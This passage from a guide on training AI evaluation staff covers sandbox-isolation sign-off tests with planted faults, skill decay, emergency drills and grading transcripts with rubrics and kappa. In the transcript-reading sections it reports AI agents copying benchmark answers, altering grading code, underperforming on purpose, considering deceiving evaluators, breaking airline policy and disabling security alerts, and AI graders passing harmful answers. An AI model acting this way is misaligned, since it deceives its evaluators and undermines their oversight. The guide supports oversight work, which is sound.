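The headline figures combine all three courses. When Bianchi and Giorcelli analyzed the courses separately, Job Instruction had a lasting positive effect on sales and productivity but did not raise the return on assets, a measure of profitability. Job Relations had the largest effect on every outcome. Only about 4% of the applicants, some 460 firms, received Job Instruction alone.

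Ten years after the course, the accounts of those firms showed that they were spending about 5.5% less on machine repairs than untrained firms, 2.5% more on regular maintenance and 6% less on injuries to workers. These modest differences fit the idea that people had learned to do their jobs properly, but they also fit the course's other content. The economists report that trained firms set standard procedures, improved the lighting, tidied the factory floor and recorded why machines broke down. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of better instruction.

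One result makes it harder to credit the teaching. Job Instruction was the course about training new workers, yet after ten years the firms that took it were about 6 percentage points less likely than untrained firms to report spending money on on-the-job training. Firms that took Job Relations were about 93 points more likely to. The accounts may not include all the instruction that took place, because a supervisor who teaches a newcomer at the machine does not need a training budget. There is no direct record of how many workers received a four-step lesson or of how well they did the job afterwards.

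In TWI's own surveys, plants that had taken Job Instruction reported about 30% fewer machine repairs by the third year but about 12% more injuries, though their spending on injuries had fallen. Bianchi and Giorcelli suggest that the plants had become both safer and better at reporting, so they recorded minor accidents that previously went unrecorded. They could not test this, and the surveys did not cover untrained firms. The same thing could easily happen in an evaluation team. If a course teaches people to record every unexpected connection, recorded faults may rise in the first months while the number of dangerous setups falls. A manager who judged the course by the fault log might then cancel it. Auditing a sample of setups before and after the course would be a fairer test.

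### What transfers to evaluation work

The factory evidence measures company performance, not error rates. A firm can raise its productivity by 27% and still have workers who leave out a step, so the evidence does not show that Job Instruction would reduce the number of open sandboxes. The study also compared the courses with no course at all, so it cannot show whether the four steps work better than another sensible use of the same hours, such as working beside a colleague for a week.

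Factory workers also got far more practice and quicker feedback than someone who isolates a sandbox twice a month. The lesson therefore has to include a sandbox that is not isolated, because the learner might otherwise never see one. Follow-up also has to last longer, because ten checked attempts, which would take part of a morning in a factory, would take about five months at two a month.

Software procedures change faster than factory jobs did, but the war provides a partial test of training when the work changes. More than half of the firms that applied had to switch to products in a different branch of industry. Bianchi and Giorcelli found that these firms gained less from the training, but the gains were still significant. TWI had taught supervisors a general way of breaking down and teaching jobs, which they could reuse for the next product. For evaluators, this suggests keeping each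 lesson short enough to rewrite and training a few instructors well, since their skill remains useful after the harness changes.

Follow-up may have mattered in the factories too. Firms that received their training early in the war gained more than those that received it in 1945. Bianchi and Giorcelli attribute this to TWI staff having more time to return to the early firms before the programme closed. This is only a correlation, and the early firms may have differed in other ways. Still, a team short of time should probably not drop the fourth step.

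*Training Within Industry in the United States*, by TWI's director (Dooley 1946), describes how offices, hospitals and farms also adopted versions of the courses during the war. Their use in offices is mildly encouraging for work done at a computer, but it isn't evidence that the method reduced errors there.

There appears to be no published trial of Job Instruction with people who run AI evaluations. A simple trial could randomly assign newcomers to a Job Instruction lesson or to the same amount of time with the breakdown sheet and a recorded demonstration. A month later, everyone would check a set of practice environments, some of them open, and the researchers would count how many people stopped at an open one. If 90% of the Job Instruction group and 60% of the comparison group would catch a particular fault, the trial would need about 32 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting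 the difference.

Few evaluation teams take on 64 newcomers in a year, so several organisations would have to pool their newcomers and agree on one lesson. Until they do, the case for the method rests on how little time it takes and on plausible reasoning about why it should work. Maria and Tom's lesson takes each of them about an hour, including the preparation and the discussion. Finding one wrong belief about an open network is worth that time, provided the team has already automated the parts of the check that software can do.

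## Practice, sign-off and refresher drills

After his lesson, Tom could test a practice environment, explain each key point and stop when he found an open connection. His team still has to decide when he may do the job on real tests without Maria, and how to make sure he can still do it a year later. The best evidence on when to let trainees work alone comes from hospitals that replaced fixed-length courses with training that lasted until each trainee reached the same required score.

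### Practising to a fixed standard

A central venous catheter is a tube that a doctor passes into a large vein, often in the neck or under the collarbone. Placing it badly can puncture an artery or a lung, and a break in sterile technique can cause a bloodstream infection. Junior doctors traditionally learned the procedure by performing it on patients.

Barsuk, McGaghie and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Simulation-Based Mastery Learning to Improve the Quality of Central Venous Catheter Placement*, trained 28 junior doctors on a realistic model of the upper body before they treated patients in intensive care. An instructor first scored each doctor on a 27-item checklist. The doctors then had two sessions of two hours, with a lecture, a demonstration and practice with feedback, and took the test again. Eleven experts had set the pass mark at 79.1%. Anyone who fell short practised more and repeated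 the test until they passed. In this approach, which educators call mastery learning, everyone has to meet the same standard but can take different amounts of time to reach it.

None of the doctors passed the first test, although all were in their second or third year of hospital training. They averaged 48% for the neck vein and 45% for the vein under the collarbone. After the four-hour course, 27 of the 28 passed for the neck vein and 25 passed for the vein under the collarbone. The rest needed less than an hour of extra practice. If the course had been a fixed length, those few would have gone on to treat patients without meeting the standard.

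The simulator-trained doctors needed an average of 1.79 needle passes per catheter on patients, compared with 2.78 for 13 doctors with traditional training. The two groups did not differ significantly in complications, but they placed only 46 catheters in total. The doctors reported their own results, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to groups.

The effect on infections was larger. *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* (2009) covers 92 junior doctors who took the course. In their intensive care unit, infections fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one catheter in place for one day). The hospital had introduced other precautions against infection, such as full-body drapes, in August 2005. Muder notes in *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect* that this was 16 months before the simulator training began. Those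 precautions are therefore a less likely explanation for the fall. Another unit in the same hospital had a rate of 5.03, but this is a single figure for the whole period, so we can't tell whether infections there were falling too.

The result held up at a community hospital, as Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues report in *Dissemination of a simulation-based mastery learning intervention reduces central line-associated bloodstream infections*. They counted 20 infections in the 23 months before the course and six in the 21 months after it, a fall from 3.82 to 1.29 per 1,000 catheter-days. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were, the reduction was 74%, with a plausible range of 26% to 91%.

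The team that designed the course ran both infection studies, which compare a hospital with itself at an earlier date. In a randomized trial, *Performance of medical residents in sterile techniques*, one group of junior doctors watched a video and practiced on a simulator, while another only watched the video. The simulator group had better sterile technique. An evaluator who leaves a network open, like a doctor who touches something unsterile, gets no immediate sign of the mistake.

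Experience with a procedure doesn't reliably show that someone can do it correctly. *Should temporary hemodialysis catheter insertion remain a requirement of nephrology residency training?* cites one study in which 17% of traditionally trained graduates passed a checklist test of catheter insertion, and another in which none of 17 trainees passed, although most had inserted catheters before. An evaluation team that introduces a test should therefore give it to experienced staff as well.

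But the team should not copy the pass mark. A doctor could get five of the 27 items wrong and still pass, and the checklist gave "maintain sterile technique" the same weight as putting on the dressing. An evaluator who missed an open connection but did everything else properly would score well on such a list. To pass the isolation check, a learner should have to get every step that affects isolation right, with mistakes allowed only on lesser matters such as the layout of the log entry.

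### Letting learners make errors

Maria corrected Tom's errors at once so that he would not practise them. Error management training does nearly the opposite. The trainer explains the basics of a piece of software, sets tasks that learners will almost certainly get wrong at first, and leaves them to work out the solutions themselves. The trainer also uses slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" to tell learners to expect errors and learn from them.

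Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 experiments with 2,183 participants. Each experiment compared error management training, which encourages learners to make errors, with either step-by-step instruction or exploration without that encouragement. Learners given error management training did better by 0.44 standard deviations on average. Most participants were students, but 21 of the experiments taught software or database searching, which makes them more relevant to evaluators than most research on training.

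The advantage of error management training was 0.20 standard deviations when the test resembled the training tasks and 0.80 when learners had to work out a new kind of solution. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with this training would beat about 58% of the comparison group on a familiar task and 79% on a new one. Keith and Frese conclude that direct instruction may work as well for a single fixed procedure, with less time and effort. That supports Maria's decision to demonstrate the steps of the isolation test. Practice with errors is better preparation for what the breakdown sheet does not cover, such as a new version of the harness with renamed network settings.

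People can learn from errors only if they notice them. The advantage was 0.56 on tasks with clear feedback and not statistically significant on tasks with unclear feedback, though the difference between the two sets of studies could be due to chance. In one experiment on database searching, the group with step-by-step instruction did better by about 0.75 standard deviations. Beginners can't easily tell good search results from bad ones, and an open sandbox gives them even less feedback.

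The trainer therefore has to supply the feedback. Maria could give Tom a practice environment with no agent in it and ask him to break the isolation in as many ways as he can. Before each attempt, he writes down whether he expects a connection to reach her server, and afterwards he checks the server's log. If he predicts wrongly about the "bridge" setting here, he loses a minute and is likely to remember the mistake.

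The instructor should also mix open and closed environments in random order. Keith and Frese describe a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three movements, either one at a time or in random order. Those who practised one at a time did better during training but worse on the test afterwards. An instructor can therefore overestimate how much learners will retain from a lesson that goes smoothly.

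### A sign-off for the isolation test

Signing someone off means putting in writing that they may do a job alone. A common method is to count supervised attempts. From September 2008, one academic medical centre required junior doctors to place at least five catheters at each body site under direct supervision before placing them there unsupervised, according to *Reduction of central venous catheter associated blood stream infections*. Counting attempts guarantees some practice and is easy to administer. It would work badly for the isolation test, because nearly all real environments are closed and a learner who wrote "go" every time would pass.

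The test therefore needs seeded faults, which are errors that someone plants on purpose to see whether the learner finds them. The design below is a proposal that no team has tried. A week after the lesson, Tom checks 14 practice environments in random order. Ten contain a fault and four are sound, but he does not know the numbers. None has an agent in it. The ten faults come from this list, with some kinds appearing twice:

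| Planted fault | What Tom has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| One component has internet access | Read the settings of every component |
| The model provider's web search is on | Look beyond the sandbox's own network rules |
| Someone has registered the fictional company's domain, but it has no website | Look up the registration |
| The network blocks connections by name but allows them by number | Try both and read the server's log |
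| The outside server is down | Check the server before trusting a failed connection |
| The connection test crashes | Read the output and refuse to count it as a pass |

The environments without faults show whether a trainee raises false alarms. Someone who writes "stop" every time would find all ten faults, but colleagues who get many false alarms soon learn to ignore them.

Most of the 14 environments need only the steps in question and take about five minutes each. If three of them are full half-hour checks, the test takes about two and a half hours. Tom has to find all ten faults, pass all four sound environments, and explain the reason for each key point in his own words. If he fails, he practises the steps he got wrong and takes the test again with different environments. After passing, he does three real setups with an assessor beside him. The assessor says nothing unless Tom is about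 to launch into an open network, in which case the attempt ends and counts as a failure.

Someone other than Maria should assess Tom, because she would be judging her own teaching and might help him without meaning to. In the catheter study, the instructor who supervised the training also scored the tests, so a colleague rescored half of them from video without knowing which came before the training. The two sets of scores agreed closely. An evaluation team can do the same with screen recordings. Its assessors also need to calibrate their judgements against one another, as graders do.

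The assessor signs and dates a record that lists the versions of the sheet and the harness. Without the versions, the record would still seem valid after a change that made the training out of date. The record should also have an expiry date.

### What clean runs prove

Suppose Tom finds all ten faults. He might still miss some in future, because a person who misses one fault in ten has a 35% chance of finding ten in a row. To see how bad his true rate could be, let p be the probability that he misses a fault. If his attempts are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

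p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten clean runs, p is about 26%. So the test rules out a learner who misses more than about a quarter of such faults, but it cannot show that Tom is reliable.

| Runs without an error | Highest error rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Completing 59 clean runs would take two and a half years at two real setups a month, but about five hours in practice environments at five minutes each. That may be worth it for someone who will check the most dangerous tests, but the runs have to vary, because finding the same planted fault 59 times is little evidence that the person would find other faults.

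A strict test also fails some good people. A learner who misses only 5% of faults has a 60% chance of finding ten out of ten, so four in ten such learners would have to retake it. One who misses 20% passes 11% of the time, but has a 29% chance of passing at least once in three attempts without improving. The extra practice between attempts is therefore essential, because without it retesting mostly gives weak candidates more chances to pass by luck.

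Teams can keep gathering evidence of evaluators' reliability after sign-off. If six evaluators each find all ten of their planted faults, the 60 successes put their average miss rate below 5%. One evaluator could still be much worse than the average, so the team should also keep individual records.

### How fast the skill fades

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results, mostly from laboratories, on how much of a skill people lose when they stop using it. Right after training there was almost no loss. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (the paper gives both figures), but only three results covered so long a gap. The loss was larger in studies that waited one to two weeks than in those that waited one to three months, probably because they tested different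 tasks.

Performance on cognitive tasks fell by 1.15 standard deviations on average, and on physical tasks by 0.75. Accuracy also declined more than speed, though there were few results for speed. The isolation check is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so skill at it is likely to fade relatively fast. More encouragingly, skill at tasks with a fixed sequence, such as a pilot's preflight checks, faded less than skill at continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, although most earlier research had suggested the opposite.

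A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who didn't use a skill lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. The skills all had a physical component, so applying these figures to keyboard work is a guess.

They are still a better guide than the claim that people can lose as much as 90% of new information within a day. That claim appears in Berkeley Lab's *On-the-job Training* (2022), written for instructors at the US research laboratory. The document cites no study for it, but suggests that readers search for the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a 19th-century psychologist who tested his own memory for nonsense syllables.

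How often a team needs refreshers depends on how much loss it will accept. If half the gain in accuracy is gone after 6.5 months, a steady decline would remove a quarter of it in a little over three months, and an exponential decline, which is fastest at the start, would do so in 2.7 months. Three months is therefore a reasonable interval for a rare task that could harm outsiders. With a yearly refresher, someone who never used the skill in between would lose roughly 70% to 90% of the gain.

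Tom isolates a sandbox twice a month, so he will probably remember the steps, but he still needs a drill with a few planted faults every three months to practise recognising an open environment. A colleague who does the job only twice a year needs to practise the whole procedure again.

Each refresher should test people before reteaching them. A test given afterwards measures how quickly they relearn, not how well they would have done the day before. If everyone finds the planted faults for a year, the team can try a longer interval. If several people miss the same fault, the team should shorten the interval and review the sheet. A half-hour test every three months for ten evaluators takes 20 hours of their time a year.

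Learners can also slow the loss by continuing to practise after they first succeed, which psychologists call overlearning. Arthur and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers learned to take apart and reassemble a machine gun, and those who practised more after their first correct attempt forgot less. Their own analysis provided little evidence on this because few studies had varied the amount of extra practice. A written procedure helps too, since people who can look up the steps don't have to remember them all. Berkeley Lab recommends one for any task of more than four or five steps.

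### Drills for emergencies

Some tasks are so rare that staff may never do them outside an emergency. At an AI company, these include switching on a safeguard found to be off, withdrawing a model from users and halting a run. Staff have little time to read instructions then, and a wrong command can make things worse, so a drill every three months is sensible here too.

The team can practise halting a run by using a harmless script in place of the agent. Partway through, the script starts contacting an outside server that the team owns. The person on duty has to notice, choose between the two stop commands, and confirm in the server's log that the contact has stopped. Then they call the person named in the specification. Other teams can compare their times with UK AISI's containment time of roughly an hour in July 2026.

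The drill should continue past the halt to include the decision to restart. In July, OpenAI's staff resumed their tests before they understood what had happened. An instructor can give the person on duty a report that the fault is fixed and see whether they ask what caused it, who else has seen something similar and how anyone knows the repair worked.

For the safeguard drill, an engineer turns off one filter in a private copy of the product. The person on duty has to find that filter, turn it back on, and send the same kind of test request as in a release check. A control panel that shows the filter as "on" is not enough to pass.

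Withdrawing a model usually involves more people. The company may offer it through its own app, a programming interface and other firms' cloud services, and each may need a separate action. The drill can use a test version available through the same channels. An observer should time the decision and the technical work separately. If the commands take two minutes but finding someone who can approve them takes 40, the company should let the person on duty act first and report afterwards, because more practice with the commands will not help.

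Teams can also learn from other people's errors without using a computer. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Joung and colleagues in which firefighters studied accounts of real fires. One group read versions in which the officer in charge had made errors, such as underestimating the resources needed, and the other read success stories. The group that read about errors later identified more problems in new scenarios. The 2026 incidents would make good material. An instructor could give staff the OpenAI team's May observation of the agents' message board and ask whom they would tell and what they would write.

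A mistake during a drill on the live service could cut off real customers, and people who expect a drill may mistake a real alarm for one. The organiser should therefore tell one person outside the exercise that it is happening, and agree on a phrase that means "this is real".

California Governor Gavin Newsom also signed an order on 18 September 2026 that asks for expert advice by 16 November on a government-verified "kill switch" for the most capable models, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). If the state adopts one, companies will need staff who have practised using it.

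### What formal rules require of a person

Berkeley Lab's guide comes closest to describing a sign-off. The instructor demonstrates the task, then carries it out following the learner's spoken instructions, and finally watches the learner explain each step before doing it. The middle stage would suit Tom's first real setup, because Maria would hear a wrong instruction before it reached the machine. Learners qualify once they have shown that they can do the task correctly and safely and have completed any other required training. Until then they work under a qualified person. The guide doesn't set a required number of runs or an expiry date, so two instructors could apply quite different standards. It sets more requirements for instructors, who need expertise in the task, its hazards and the emergency procedures, as well as teaching skill. They may decline the role if they don't feel qualified.

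The European Union's rules for evaluators are in a voluntary code for AI developers, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The obligation falls on the company, so evaluators do not obtain a licence or take an examination under the code. The second exemption means that a shortage of trained people can leave a model without an outside evaluation.

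California has gone further in regulating who may do the work. Assembly Bill 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, bars anyone not registered with the state from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These audits cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so many ordinary evaluation runs would probably fall outside the definition. The governor's later order brings the opening of the registry forward to 2027, but Mondaq gives the deadline as both 1 May and 1 December.

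To register, an auditor supplies contact details, a list of the laws it audits against, a description of its services, its standard operating procedure and any relevant certifications it holds. These requirements don't include a course or test for the people doing the audit. The law is much stricter about independence. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, accept a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for its subject matter at that company in the previous 12 months. This fits the law's purpose, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as preventing AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology.

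A companion law, Senate Bill 813, creates a voluntary higher tier for organisations that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria. It could ask applicants how they sign off the individuals who do the work and how many planted faults those people have found, because an auditor who is independent of a company can still miss an open sandbox.

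## Training people who grade outputs and read transcripts

Someone who tests a sandbox can check their result against an outside server's log. People who grade a model's answers or read its transcripts seldom have such a record. Two careful readers can reach different verdicts on the same transcript, and often the only way to settle it is to ask a third. Trainers therefore have to teach everyone the same standard and then check that they keep to it.

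### What a score can hide

Most tests of AI agents record only whether the final result matched the expected one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody should rely on such a score without examining what the agent did. They read hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks, grouped the problems they found, and compared them with those METR, UK AISI and others had reported.

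| Problem | What a reader may find in the transcript |
|---|---|
| The score is too high | The agent looked up the answers online, returned a hard-coded result or altered the grading code |
| The score is too low | A tool was missing, the model refused the task or underperformed on purpose, or the grader rejected a correct answer |
| The score is right but a poor guide to real use | The budget ran out halfway, every agent got stuck on the same pop-up window, or the code works but is too messy to use |
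| The score is right but hides a danger | The agent charged a customer more than double the correct amount, broke a stated rule, or considered deceiving its evaluators before answering honestly |

Some of these problems are large enough to change a conclusion. In one test of online research, agents came across the benchmark's data in a public repository, recognised it and copied the answers. On another benchmark, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, so evaluators underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

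Kirgis and colleagues give an example of a hidden danger from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which the agent works for an airline and a second model plays the customer. They picked 13 tasks in which the customer presses for something the airline's policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often in these tasks. An airline that compared only the scores would have had no reason to prefer either model.

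Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that build software for analysing transcripts, so they have an interest in its conclusion. The examples are still good evidence because many come from other groups' published work.

### Choosing what to look for

Readers asked to look for "anything odd" will each invent their own standard. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide first what they want to learn, because this determines which reading errors matter. If the aim is to find out whether an agent ever deletes a database, a false alarm wastes a few minutes but a miss could be serious, so readers should flag anything doubtful. If the aim is to estimate how much shortcuts raise the average score, false alarms and misses both distort the estimate.

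The evaluator then confirms that the transcript is complete. Nobody can judge whether an agent broke its instructions without seeing them, and the instructions may be spread across the benchmark, the harness and the model provider's settings.

The next step is to write the rubric, the rules a grader uses to score an output or a transcript. The evaluator starts from a general question, reads some transcripts, and narrows the question into a set of conditions that a reader can check.

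The last step is to compare the readers' labels with the scores. If nearly all the shortcuts occur in runs that failed anyway, they have not inflated the score much. This comparison can also expose a bad rubric. If a rubric for causes of failure matches more successful runs than failed ones, it may well be measuring something else.

### Training readers to a common standard

The rubric that Kirgis and colleagues used on the airline tasks is a good model for a trainer. It decides whether the agent or the test was to blame for a failed run. They wrote it for AI graders, but a person could follow it too:

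1. If the run passed, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the airline's written policy, blame the agent. Where the policy is ambiguous, treat the agent as having complied.
3. If the agent ignored the main things the customer asked for, blame the agent.
4. Look for a fault in the test, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database, or a request with more than one reasonable meaning.
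5. Blame the test only if the agent passed steps 2 and 3 and a fault from step 4 best explains the failure. Cite the evidence in the transcript.

The order of the steps probably matters, because a reader who started at step 4 could find some ambiguity in many tasks and excuse an agent that had plainly broken the policy. Step 2 also settles a borderline case in advance, so readers don't have to argue about it each time it comes up. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* likewise recommends stating precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. It also recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, since a rubric that covers only harm rewards a model for refusing everything.

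Once there is a draft rubric, the trainer chooses perhaps 30 transcripts, some clear and some borderline, and every trainee grades all of them alone so that the verdicts are independent. Trainees should note the passage that decided each case, because the trainer then compares the verdicts and has the trainees argue about their disagreements.

Some disagreements end quickly when one reader points to a line the other overlooked, but others expose a gap in the rubric. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test by finding a loophole that Anthropic considered a better solution for the user. Two graders could defend opposite verdicts on that result until the rubric specifies whether the test measures following the expected route or solving the customer's problem.

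OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* contains another good case for practice. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. One reader might label this a dangerous act and another an honest misunderstanding. A rubric with separate entries for what the agent did and why would let them agree on the action even if they never agree on the reason.

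There is some evidence that discussion helps graders agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, talk through their disagreements and revise their scores. They report that discussion was important for high agreement. But people also change their scores to please a senior colleague or to end the meeting, so agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that they now share a standard.

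After trainees argue over the cases they graded differently, the trainer revises the rubric, adds those cases to it as examples, and has everyone grade a new set alone. Trainees who regraded the old set might only remember what the group decided. If trainees still disagree on the new set, they argue and revise the rubric again, then grade another new set.

A revised rubric can also change old results. In February 2026 Anthropic used an improved search to look for cheating in Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts from one test and found three cases that the original search had missed. The score fell only from 53.1% to 53.0%, but Anthropic had to recheck the transcripts to know that the effect was small.

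Psychologists developed this kind of teaching, called frame-of-reference training, for managers who appraise staff. The trainer explains the standard, has people rate practice examples, and shows them how their ratings differ from those of experts. A 2012 meta-analysis by Roch and colleagues found that it made ratings more accurate, though by less than an earlier meta-analysis had suggested. Appraising an employee differs from reading hundreds of steps of an agent's work, so the benefit may not be the same size.

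Trained readers' standards can still drift. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. He had expected his standard to shift and had written a script to check, which showed a drop of three quarters of a level. This is one person's account of eight reports, but most readers would not have noticed the change.

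The team should mix transcripts with known answers into live work, in the same format as the rest. Some should contain a planted fault, and others should be sound but resemble faulty ones. If a reader starts to miss the faults or flag the sound transcripts, the trainer goes back over the shared examples with that person. The team should mark the test transcripts in its database, out of readers' view, so that nobody later counts a planted fault as a real one.

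### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of transcripts on which two readers give the same verdict. It is misleading when problems are rare, because two readers who flag very little will agree most of the time whatever they flag. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

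Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Suppose two readers each go through the same 200 transcripts:

| | Second reader flags | Second reader does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 10 | 10 |
| First reader does not flag | 10 | 170 |

Two readers agree on 180 of 200 transcripts, so the observed agreement is 90%. Each reader flags 20 transcripts, or 10%. If they flagged at random at that rate, both would flag 1% of the transcripts (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would flag 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

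The low figure reflects a real problem, because when one of these readers flags a transcript, the other agrees only half the time. A colleague who flagged nothing would also agree with the first reader on 90% of the transcripts, but the kappa between them would be 0.

Kappa is also imprecise when few cases are flagged. In this example the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.65, so a kappa of 0.55 on the next 200 transcripts would not be good evidence that the team had improved. A team can't use the same target for every job either, because kappa depends on how common the problem is as well as on how well people read. The table of counts is more useful to a trainer than kappa alone, because it shows which transcripts to discuss.

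### How much graders disagree about AI systems

Even specialists who examine the same material closely reach different verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues checked all 50 airline tasks for faults in the test and judged that 25 had one. A team at Amazon had checked the same tasks separately. Two AI models also graded them with the five-step rubric. The published counts give these kappas against the verdicts of the paper's own reviewers:

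| Grader | Tasks flagged | Agreement with the reviewers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 72% | 0.44 |

GPT-5 has the same kappa as the two readers in the example, although its agreement is 72% and theirs was 90%. The reviewers judged half of the airline tasks faulty, so chance agreement was only 50%.

The human reviewers and Amazon's team disagreed on nine tasks. The reviewers flagged five of them, and Amazon's team flagged the other four. If the reviewers were right, the AI models missed few faults but raised many false alarms. The models may look better here than they would elsewhere, because the reviewers had developed the rubric on the same benchmark. They also checked the tasks by hand after getting the models' first results, which could have influenced their judgments.

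These verdicts can greatly change a result. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that models did so on only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a larger study, compared automatic graders with human labels on tau2-bench, a related benchmark in which agents serve customers of an airline and a shop. Im recorded 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's scoring compares the final state of the database with the correct one, while an AI judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

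Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations. They recorded whether the agent had done the task, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database. In 11 conversations, they found that the agent had made a change the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The AI judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. A judge based on a stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

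A simple check that used no AI model also caught all 11. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. The check requires the right answer in advance, so it can't replace a judge for conversations with real customers, where nobody has written one down. Tests usually do have a right answer on record, and transcript readers should compare the transcript with the record of what changed before they form an opinion of how well the conversation went.

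The benchmark's official score can also be wrong, so a grader who disagrees with it is sometimes right. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the same airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the agents' changes to the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

Agreement can be even lower when the question is about quality. Baig and colleagues built a test that asked which of two research proposals was better. They kept only 92 pairs on which researchers tended to agree, and still estimated that a human researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would match the chosen answer half the time, so on a scale like kappa's, which corrects for chance, the human figure is about 0.54 and the model's is 0.20.

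Having more people grade each example helps most when the question is a matter of opinion. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated ways of dividing a fixed budget of ratings. Using many examples with a few raters each worked best for comparing a model with the majority's verdict. Capturing the range of opinion on something like offensiveness generally took more than ten raters per example, where three to five are usual. Whether an agent contacted an outside server has one right answer, so a team should have a couple of trained people read as many of those transcripts as they can. The team would need a larger panel to judge how upsetting an answer is.

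### Checking an AI grader against people

No team can read everything, so companies increasingly use AI models as graders. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company gives developers three priorities: defining what they want to measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting statistical uncertainty. The company also recommends involving subject experts in test design to establish what an appropriate response would be.

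Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists the faults that concern Anthropic. AI graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from the same company. They may also pass an answer because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful instructions. A trainer can turn each fault into a test. For example, an expert can take an answer that the grader marked as a fail, add a polite warning and some padding, and see whether the verdict changes.

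Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating a grader against human labels on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric, with equal numbers from each class. The people should label the transcripts before seeing the grader's verdicts. The evaluator then reports the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases it finds.

Equal numbers of faulty and sound examples make it easier to estimate both kinds of error, but precision on such a set can greatly overstate precision in live work, where problems may be rare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty airline tasks and wrongly flagged nine of the 25 sound ones, so 73% of its flags were correct. Suppose a grader with the same error rates scanned 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contained a problem. It would find 96 of them but also raise 3,564 false alarms, so only 2.6% of its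 flags would be correct. People would have to read more than a third of the transcripts to separate the real problems from the false alarms.

Someone also has to read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader did not flag. Even if all 299 transcripts in a sample are clean, almost 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain a problem (at 95% confidence), or nearly 100 out of 10,000.

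One objection to AI graders is that they have the same weaknesses as the agents they grade, so somebody has to check the grader, and then the checker. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and a competent grader. The tau2-bench results are a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, since the judge only had to notice a forbidden cancellation. Having experts read a sample shows a team how often they and the grader differ on the question at hand, though in principle somebody would still have to check the experts.

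### When graders agree on the wrong answer

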